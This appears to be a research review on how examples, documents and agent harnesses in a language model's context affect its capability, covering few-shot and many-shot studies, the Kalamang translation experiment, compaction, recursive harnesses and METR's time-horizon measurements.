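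Fine-tuning provided evidence that does not depend on the length of the context window. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, always with eight documents in the prompt. Models trained with eight documents on the question's subject learned to use helpful documents better, but became less accurate without documents and more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. When tested with eight irrelevant documents, they scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than models trained with only irrelevant documents.

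Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which earlier studies associate with stored knowledge. The researchers also found that training with relevant context made the weight changes larger in attention relative to those in the feed-forward networks. When they allowed only the feed-forward networks to change, the models did better without context. When only attention could change, the models made better use of helpful documents but were also easier to mislead.

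The effect depends on the task. When small models were trained on artificial problems, more demonstrations during training made them rely more on context for rules that operate on binary digits or letters, but made little or no difference for single-digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to rely on context only when the demonstrations make the problem easier to learn.

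Their mathematical argument shows only that the least information a model's weights must hold for a given accuracy cannot increase as the context window grows, because a model with a long window can always ignore the extra text and do what a model with a short window does. This minimum may decrease, but the argument does not show that training will find a solution that stores less in the weights.

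Another explanation is that distant text is hard to learn from, and that small models trained on little data cannot overcome the difficulty. Both explanations could be true, but if difficulty is the main cause, the best window should grow with more data and larger models. The experiment cannot test this well, because its largest model has less than 1/200 of GPT-3's parameters and it fixed the token budget at 1/30 of GPT-3's. It also measured only short tasks without demonstrations, so a model that scored worse on those tasks may still have become better at learning from a long prompt.

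## Adding examples to later models, from none to thousands

A million-token context window can hold thousands of examples, but recent models often gain little from even the first few. Some instruction-tuned models do worse with examples than without them.

### From zero to eight examples

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five instruction-tuned models sort 200 news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model finds more of a category's articles and puts fewer wrong ones in it. The column headings give the number of demonstrations.

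| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The best number of demonstrations ranged from zero to eight. The small gains of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini may be due to chance, since Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains of that size would take about 700 articles. The changes in the Llama models are too large to be explained by chance. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.34 from one demonstration. Llama 3.3 70B, with almost nine times as many parameters, did best with none and fell from 0.907 to 0.635 with two. In the GPT-3 experiments, by contrast,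 larger models had tended to gain more from demonstrations.

The drop first looked even worse because of a fault in the program that read the category from each answer. With five demonstrations, the program failed on 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and the model scored 0.256. With a corrected program, it scored 0.785. Dwivedi and Soni blame long answers that name the category in the middle of a sentence. But the original program, as they print it, searches the whole answer for a category name and should have found it, so the cause of the fault is unclear. The corrected program takes the first category name it finds, which may be the wrong one when an answer mentions several.

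Dwivedi and Soni suggest, but did not test, that one or two examples lead Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the examples themselves, while more examples bring it back to short answers. A simpler possible explanation is that three or fewer demonstrations cannot cover all four categories, while five or eight can. Liu's prompts in which every animal was a cat had shown that models favour labels that appear in the prompt. This would not explain why Gemini Flash Lite was unaffected. The study also used one fixed set of demonstrations for each shot count and always grouped them by category, so another selection or order might have produced different curves.

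The sharp drop in Llama 3.1 8B's performance with eight demonstrations is just as puzzling. Dwivedi and Soni think the model couldn't handle the longer prompt, but eight short news items take up only a few hundred tokens of its 128,000-token window.

In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (November 2026) avoid several of these problems. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and repeated each few-shot test with ten different sets of demonstrations. They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible labels, so there was no written answer to misread.

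Again, the best number of demonstrations depended on the model. Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15 on all three datasets, and Llama 3.1 8B with one. No model did best with none, but this is weaker evidence that demonstrations help than it seems, because the researchers tried nine set-ups on each dataset, only one of them without demonstrations, and picked the best afterwards.

A single demonstration could also push a model towards one label. On MNLI, a dataset with three equally common labels, 26% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers without demonstrations would have had to change for the three labels to come out equally often. After one demonstration labelled "neutral", 61% would have had to change. Phi-4-mini gave almost every MNLI item the same label when it had five demonstrations or fewer. With 15, its accuracy reached 81%, level with Gemma 2, which is more than twice its size.

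### When the model already knows the task

A model that scores 0.9 without examples has little room to improve, and instruction tuning may already have taught it the task. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, examined this on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a marked box.

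After Cheng and colleagues corrected the program that scored answers on GSM8K, most recent models did at least as well without worked solutions in the prompt as with eight of them. The program had taken the last number in each answer as the result and ignored the box where models were told to put it. Models without worked solutions followed that instruction and sometimes lost the point for a correct answer, while models with them copied a layout that the program could read. This had made the worked solutions seem to help. Choosing them by similarity, variety or difficulty made little difference, and solutions written by stronger models helped only occasionally.

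The worked solutions seem to have had little influence on the reasoning. Replacing half of their tokens with "XXX" hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B. Older models such as Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B clearly gained from worked solutions, but the newer and smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. A model's training therefore mattered more than its size. Newer models may also have seen many similar problems in training, since both test collections date from 2021.

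Evidence is mixed on whether examples in the prompt help DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) reports that few-shot prompts often made its performance worse because it relied too heavily on the examples. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), however, its accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The difference probably lies in the task. Examples can show a model where customers draw the line between four stars and five, which it cannot work out by reasoning alone.

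Demonstrations can also mislead a model when every label is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review sentences. They replaced some with negated versions, such as one that begins "I can't say" and then calls the film wonderful, and changed the labels to "negative" to match. The more sentences they replaced, the worse the models did on ordinary reviews, with the largest drops in smaller models. Some models scored lower than they had with no demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a prompt full of negations leads a model to treat ordinary reviews as if they were negated too.

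Some models also reach their best score well before the prompt is full. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) found that adding relevant examples eventually lowered some models' scores at classifying software requirements. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 on an algebra task levelled off at about ten examples and usually fell beyond 50.

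### Thousands of examples for tasks with many labels

Most of these tasks have only a few possible answers. When a task has dozens, the model has more to learn from the examples. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, accuracy levelled off at 16 to 32 examples with two labels, but was still rising at 128 with many labels.

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) gave models with about 7 billion parameters up to 2,000 demonstrations, and sometimes more, on five classification tasks. The tasks with the most labels were Banking-77, in which models sort bank customers' questions into 77 types, and Clinic-150, in which they sort requests to a digital assistant into 151. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by as much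 as 50.8.

Probability explains part of this. If 151 labels are equally common, ten random demonstrations leave about 94% of them without an example. A hundred leave about half, and a thousand leave almost none. With only two labels, ten demonstrations nearly always cover both.

In the same study, Llama 2 was more accurate on Clinic-150 with a longer window. The original model has a window of about 4,000 tokens, enough for some 180 demonstrations, and its best accuracy was 60.9%. The 80,000-token version, which has the same number of parameters, has room for about 3,600 demonstrations and reached 89.3%. Its extra training on long texts may account for some of the difference, but its accuracy rose steadily as more demonstrations were added.

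#### Compared with retrieval and fine-tuning

A developer can also search the training set for the examples most similar to each new case and put only those in the prompt, instead of filling the window. Choosing examples this way helped much more when the prompt was short. On Banking-77, retrieved examples beat random ones by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. A practical advantage of a large random set is that the model can process it once and reuse the stored keys and values for every question, whereas retrieved examples need processing each time.

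*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines the two methods by adding a few similar examples to a large, stored set. This matched or beat the best alternative for selecting examples, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

Fine-tuning needed somewhat more data than prompting. With the same small number of examples, prompting usually gave better results than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights. On Clinic-150, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning beat prompting when given the same number of examples. On most tasks, though, full fine-tuning with far more examples than the context window could hold gave the highest accuracy. A fine-tuned model also takes less compute to run, because it doesn't process thousands of demonstrations for every answer. Bertsch and colleagues note that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be a better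 choice than prompting with 1,000 when compute at inference matters.

#### Whether the examples need one another

In an ordinary transformer, the thousandth demonstration can attend to the 999 before it. A long prompt might help because this lets the model gradually work out the boundaries between labels, or because the new case has more demonstrations to draw on. To test these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues divided the demonstrations into blocks. Each block could attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, while the new case could still attend to everything.

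On Banking-77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to keep 95% of full attention's accuracy. With blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy was close to zero, so each demonstration needs to be processed with some others. Once the blocks were large enough, adding more of them raised accuracy considerably. The gain from a long prompt therefore comes mainly from the number of demonstrations the new case can use, and does not depend on processing them all together.

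Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the model looks up relevant examples when it makes its prediction. Their test does not prove this, because a model could also combine evidence from all the examples without passing information between them. Von Oswald and colleagues built an attention layer that does this by performing a single step of gradient descent.

The order of the examples also matters less in a long prompt, as long as it is random. Reordering 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many answers as reordering ten. But grouping 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. This fits the block experiment. If the model processes a demonstration mainly in relation to its neighbours, it helps for those neighbours to have different labels.

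Stronger models gained less from the additional examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved on Clinic-150 but levelled off early as the number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 3,000. Part of their improvement came from learning which labels existed, since they made up fewer labels that didn't. The smaller models could not make that mistake, because the researchers had restricted them to valid labels.

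### Finding a similar example or using them all

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested more directly whether models depend on similar examples. For each new case, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it or the 10% least similar. They then divided the score without the least similar examples by the score without the most similar ones. If a model scores 75 without the least similar examples and 60 without the most similar ones, the ratio is 1.25, which means that the similar examples mattered more. A ratio of 1 means that similarity made no difference.

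The ratio was high for classification and close to 1 for mathematics, summarising and most other reasoning tasks. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, two models with about 70 billion parameters did nearly as well with only the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the test input as with all of them, especially in long prompts. This supports the idea that the models rely on close matches in these tasks.

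Zou and colleagues used the ratio to build ManyICLBench, a benchmark with two groups of tasks. In "similar-sample" tasks, a few close matches are enough. "All-sample" tasks are supposed to require learning from the whole set, but the ratio can't establish this, because a task on which demonstrations make no difference would also have a ratio of 1. The researchers found that on some of these tasks, new demonstrations helped little more than repeating old ones.

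Every model improved on similar-sample tasks as the prompt grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. But on all-sample tasks, many models stopped improving after the first few thousand tokens, and some then got worse.

### Worked solutions and newer models

Whether many examples help with reasoning depends strongly on the model's training. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 problems with full solutions. Ordinary instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse. Reasoning models usually improved on mathematics, even those with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two reasoning models. DetectiveQA is a test with questions about detective stories.

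| Task | Qwen3-14B, 16 examples | Qwen3-14B, 128 examples | GPT-5.2, 16 examples | GPT-5.2, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 66.2 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Number theory | 86.7 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 72.7 | 80.5 | 85.7 |

Even among reasoning models, the benefit of adding examples varies by task. GPT-5.2 gained on DetectiveQA but not on geometry, while Qwen3-14B did the reverse.

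Worked solutions that resembled the new problem gave worse results than dissimilar ones. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods. The order of the solutions mattered more as their number grew, whereas Bertsch and colleagues found the opposite for classification. Chung and colleagues therefore arranged the solutions so that each led smoothly to the next, as in a textbook. With 64 geometry examples, this ordering raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 it added only 0.2 points.

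Chung and colleagues argue that the models learn methods from the solutions. To test this, they kept every problem and its answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. Even so, Qwen3-8B kept almost nine tenths of its gain from the additional examples, and Qwen3-14B kept about half. Much of the improvement must have come from something other than the methods, such as the problems and answers themselves.

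Other studies of recent models also found modest gains or none:

- *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested predictions from tables of data. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% and o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, by about 1.8%. The accuracy of o3-mini fell between 64 and 512.
- *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that hundreds of examples gave worse results than a few on academic tests, partly because the models made more mistakes of format. It suggests that GPT-4.1 already knew the material well enough to need only a few examples.
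- In *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of reading physics measurements, the examples filled about 100,000 tokens. In early trials, some models repeated the answer to an example instead of working out their own.

Looking for a similar example works well when similar inputs have the same label, but, as the last result shows, it fails when each answer requires its own calculation.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

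In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could translate between English and Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia, when its prompt included a 500-page grammar, a word list and some additional sentence pairs. It translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Kalamang was almost entirely absent from the model's training text, so this looked like strong evidence that a model could learn a new skill from an explanation in its prompt.

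Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the grammar the model had learned from. The grammar explains how the language works, but it also contains more than a thousand example sentences with translations. The researchers separated the explanations from the examples and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored translations by chrF++, which measures how much the characters and words overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100. Lengths are in words and punctuation marks.

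| Material in the prompt | Length | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's sentence pairs, word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

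Adding the book's explanations to its examples did not improve translation into English. The whole book improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points over the examples alone, but that gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers formatted the example sentences neatly and glossed each one word by word. Across prompts, the score closely followed the share of words in the test sentences that also appeared in the prompt. This may also be why the explanations helped on their own, since they mention many Kalamang words.

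Much less text could do almost as well. When Aycock and colleagues chose five example sentences for each word of the sentence to be translated, the prompts averaged about 800 words, and the score into Kalamang was 38.9, higher than with the whole book. They also fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's sentence pairs, which took an hour on one chip. That model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, level with Gemini when given the whole book, but only 28.6 into English.

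The pattern was similar for two languages that Gemini already knew to some extent. The grammar book made no real difference to translation into Nepali and lowered the score for Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2.

Aycock and colleagues also questioned the comparison with a human learner. The learner was not fluent in Kalamang but rated both the model's translations and their own, and the original tests had only 50 short sentences in each direction.

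The reply changes the explanation for the result, but the model still scored four times as high when translating into Kalamang with all the material in its prompt as without it. The experiment also doesn't rule out that other models can learn from grammatical explanations. The prompt required a translation on the first line of the answer, which left Gemini no room to work through the rules first. A reasoning model that analysed the sentence before translating it might make better use of the rules.

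### What model size changes

ManyICLBench includes small and large models from the same families, so their gains can be compared. The table gives average scores at three prompt lengths.

| Model | Similar-sample, 1,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | All-sample, 1,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 37.3 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
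| Qwen2 7B | 30.2 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 39.5 | 37.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 36.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

On similar-sample tasks, 64,000 tokens of examples added 38 points to the smaller Llama model's score and 40 to the larger one's, and 37 and 41 points for the smaller and larger Qwen2 models. The larger models were better at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but they gained only slightly more from the examples. A 7-billion-parameter model already seems able to look up a similar case well. On all-sample tasks, the larger models scored clearly higher from the start, and more examples hardly changed any of the scores.

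At 128,000 tokens, the larger Llama model fell behind the smaller one on all-sample tasks. On mathematics problems, it often got stuck repeating itself. Zou and colleagues suspect that its developers had fine-tuned it on too few texts of that length. Qwen2 72B, which is about the same size, did not decline. The researchers ran the largest models with each weight stored less precisely, but a check suggested that this did not change the trend.

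A larger model can even benefit less from demonstrations if it has already learned what they would show. Extra examples help most when they contain something the model lacks, such as the meaning of 151 labels, the difference between a four-star and a five-star rating, or the words of an unfamiliar language. Once the prompt covers this information, or if the model already had it, further examples mostly make the prompt more expensive and add chances for error.

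Training can change how much a model gains from a long prompt. *MachineLearningLM* describes a model trained specifically to learn from many examples in tables. Its accuracy rose by more than 15% when the number of examples increased from 8 to 512, over three times the improvement of GPT-5-mini. It kept improving up to 1,024 examples, in prompts up to four times as long as those it had trained on.

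## Capability gained through context in deployed systems

Once a developer has released a model, its weights normally stay the same, but users can still change what it reads. The argument that context length is a lever on capability has four steps:

1. The weights are fixed at release.
2. A longer prompt can hold more examples, documents, tool results and records of past work.
3. With more of this material, the model can do things it could not do before.
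4. Whoever writes the prompt decides what goes into it.

If all four hold, a model can become more capable after release without further training and without any decision by its developer.

Fixed weights are a safe assumption for a downloaded model that nobody fine-tunes, but less so for a commercial service, where the company may replace the model without changing the product name. The context window, which the developer sets before release, also limits prompt length. Once a model is released, improvements come mostly from the software that chooses what to put in the window.

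Adding material to the prompt makes a model more capable only on some tasks. A thousand demonstrations made Llama 2 much better at sorting requests into many categories, but two demonstrations made Llama 3.3 70B worse at sorting news. Material beyond a model's effective context length may add nothing. On a long task, users write only a small part of the prompt, since most of it comes from the model's earlier output and the tools it uses.

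### How an agent uses its window

An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that builds the prompts, runs the tools and calls the model again. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold.

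The harness first sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the task. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run a test. The harness runs the command, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and calls the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so its only information about its earlier work is what the harness includes in the prompt.

Suppose the instructions take up 10,000 tokens and each action with its result adds 2,000. A context window of 200,000 tokens is full after 95 actions, and a window of a million is full after 495. Each call resends the whole history, so the harness submits about 250 million tokens over 495 calls. Storing the keys and values avoids most of the repeated computation.

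When the history of a task no longer fits in the context window, the harness has to remove something. It can delete old material by a fixed rule, such as clearing the results of early tool calls. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes this as competitive with summarising. Three widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, instead summarise the history by default, which developers call compaction. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), harnesses normally start compaction at a set number of tokens and follow fixed rules for what to keep. Some developers have made compaction part of the model's training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

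A summary may omit a detail that becomes important later. If it records that a bug is fixed but leaves out two failed attempts, the agent may try them again if the bug returns. Agents can avoid some of these losses by keeping notes in files and rereading them when needed. They can also hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate model call with its own context window. The sub-agent might read fifty files and return one paragraph, so that only the paragraph enters the main agent's window.

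### Models that search their own input

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, kept the user's text out of the model's context window. Their harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes short programs that search the text, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to further model calls. The results go into other variables, and the model sees only a shortened printout.

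The researchers tested GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, with several ways of handling the same text. CodeQA consists of questions about a body of program code, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must consider nearly every pair of entries. Scores run from 0 to 100.

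| How GPT-5 handled the text | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text as a variable, no further model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text as a variable, one level of further calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
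| Text as a variable, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The score of zero on BrowseComp-Plus only means that the documents did not fit in the context window. The results on OOLONG-Pairs are more informative because the 32,000-token input fits easily. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, too many for the model to go through in one answer, but a program can loop over them. Compaction did not help because summarizing removes entries that the task needs.

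GPT-5 improved here by having less text in its context window at a time. Performance therefore depends on access to material, and a long window is only one way to provide it.

The comparison with compaction is not quite fair because Zhang and colleagues, to save money, used the weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries but GPT-5-mini for the further calls in their own method. The OOLONG result is also uncertain, because a gain of 12 points on 50 tasks is about six tasks. A simpler change worked just as well for finding documents. Putting the documents in a file instead of the prompt of the coding agent OpenCode raised GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 0 to 94, but its score on OOLONG-Pairs only from 3.1 to 4.8.

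How much a model gains from this method also depends on its training. Qwen3-8B did poorly with the recursive harness at first, but its scores rose by a median of 28% after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 records of a much larger model using the method. Adding more levels of calls does not always help. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led these models to make redundant calls, which greatly increased running time and token use.

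### Keeping a record of earlier work

Other experiments varied what an agent keeps from its own past steps. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained agents to write notes as they work through long material. In one set-up, called context folding, the agent continues in a new window with its notes and the steps taken since the latest note. With the same weights, one version of the model scored 34.4% when it had to finish within a single window, 46.6% with context folding, and 59.1% when it could also go back to an earlier point based on its confidence.

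This version filled its first context window in 40.4% of attempts, so the ability to continue past that point probably accounts for much of the gain. Context folding and compaction both let the agent continue, so comparing them gives better evidence of the value of the record itself. In a differently trained version, context folding scored 66.3%, only slightly better than compaction, but used fewer tokens because the agent had less recent work to repeat.

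The form of the record mattered more in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that repeatedly try to improve a solution. The baseline harness kept only the most recent attempts. Folding, which here keeps a separate record of each earlier attempt that the agent can look up, improved results by 8.6% on average and came first for all three models on both benchmarks. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, it raised the agent's average speed-up from 1.17 to 1.29 times. Compaction, which keeps a single summary, improved results by only 0.3% on average. An agent needs to know which solutions it has tried and how each performed, and a single summary tends to blur these details.

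Compaction looks better when the context window is very tight. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a paper on a compaction product, reports that compaction let an agent solve 12 percentage points more of the long tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The gain appeared only if the agent worked long enough to need compaction and the harness started it early enough. In a separate test of recall, a model with 1.2 billion parameters did better with summaries than with the full history. A shorter text may be easier for such a small model to use, even if some information is missing.

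Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal what information is lost in compaction, as the title of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests. The benchmark in *CTXAgent* therefore mixes programming problems with planted facts and standing rules that the agent needs later, so the agent can fail if it loses one.

### How much the harness matters

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model with different harnesses. After allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. But some models did worse with a harness that helped others. The results of a second study of whole harnesses seem to conflict with these findings.

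METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no advantage to running models in either product. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, which is practically a tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of resamples. Raising the token budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

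The baselines explain part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared harnesses built for a particular benchmark with one general-purpose harness, and they warn that the specialised ones may not work as well elsewhere. METR compared harnesses that were all reasonably suited to its tasks. A poor harness can therefore keep a model from doing much of what it can do, while the choice between good ones may matter little. Neither study isolates the effect of context, because a harness also determines the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts.

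### METR's time horizons

METR measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives a model many tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals H. The model's 80% horizon is shorter, and would be a quarter of H if b were 1.

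Task-completion time horizons have grown quickly. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave figures of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. It found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold in a year.

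The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older set of tasks contained few long ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

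METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because it can usually check the answers automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's data with figures for real work at OpenAI. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

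### Why the horizons do not isolate context

A model with a longer horizon usually also has different weights, more training in reasoning and a newer harness. METR chooses each model's harness after testing it on a small set of tasks, so the harness can differ between models. The rise in horizons therefore combines all these improvements, and context may account for a large or small part of it.

A time horizon also does not measure how much text an agent reads or how long it runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. A task that takes a person 27 hours might therefore fit in one context window or need several.

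METR excludes tasks that are easy to split up, such as searching 10 million words for particular facts, although a longer window or a recursive harness should help most with these. But its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs some record of its earlier steps to do this.

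To isolate the effect of context length, researchers would have to run the same weights on the same long tasks with different window sizes, such as 50,000, 200,000 and a million tokens, while keeping the tools and total token budget fixed. METR's comparison of harnesses comes closest to this, but it did not vary window length.

### Can context replace learning on the job?

A new employee usually becomes much more useful over the first months. METR's horizons measure little of this kind of learning, because the tasks are self-contained and the people who set the human times were also new to them. METR compares its results to the work of a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project well.

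The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that language models' inability to keep learning from experience is a major obstacle to replacing human workers. He compared using current models to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing instructions for the next student based on what went wrong. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in an interview with Patel that year that language models learn by imitating text and lack a way to keep learning from their own experience. On this view, lasting skill requires changes to the weights or a different kind of system.

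Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He expected that broad training and learning within the context window could provide most of what is needed, even if nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights on the job. He thought that a million tokens already corresponds to days of human learning and that longer windows are an engineering problem.

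The estimate of days is about right. A million tokens is about 700,000 words, which would take 47 hours, or about six working days, to read at 250 words a minute. At the same rate, a working year of 1,800 hours would be almost 40 million tokens, more than any context window now on sale. But employees do not remember everything either, so the comparison depends on how well an agent's notes preserve what matters.

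The experiments described so far support parts of both positions. Examples in the prompt were enough for a model to sort requests into many categories and translate into Kalamang fairly well, since these tasks mainly require facts that fit in a text. But fine-tuning on more examples than the context window could hold usually gave better classification. Qwen3-8B needed fine-tuning before it could use the recursive harness well, which suggests that a skill can be hard to acquire from instructions alone.

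The dispute is mainly about how much of what a person learns on the job can be written down. A file can hold a list of a company's customers or the reasons for an old decision, but perhaps not the judgement that comes from handling hundreds of cases, although a model could read the cases themselves. A direct test would be to give two copies of a model the same job for several months, one with notes and a long context window and the other with regular weight updates.

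Whether a deployed system learns through retraining or from notes placed in its context also affects who controls the learning. The developer of a closed model decides whether to retrain it and can test the new version before release. Notes accumulate separately in each customer's system, so two copies of the same model may differ widely in what they can do after a few months.

### Why a short test gives only a lower bound

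A model's ability at a task is the best result that anyone can get from it, so a test with one prompt and one harness gives only a lower bound on that ability. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with the text in its prompt, 58 with the recursive harness, and 76 with more levels of calls. Someone who had run only the first test might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

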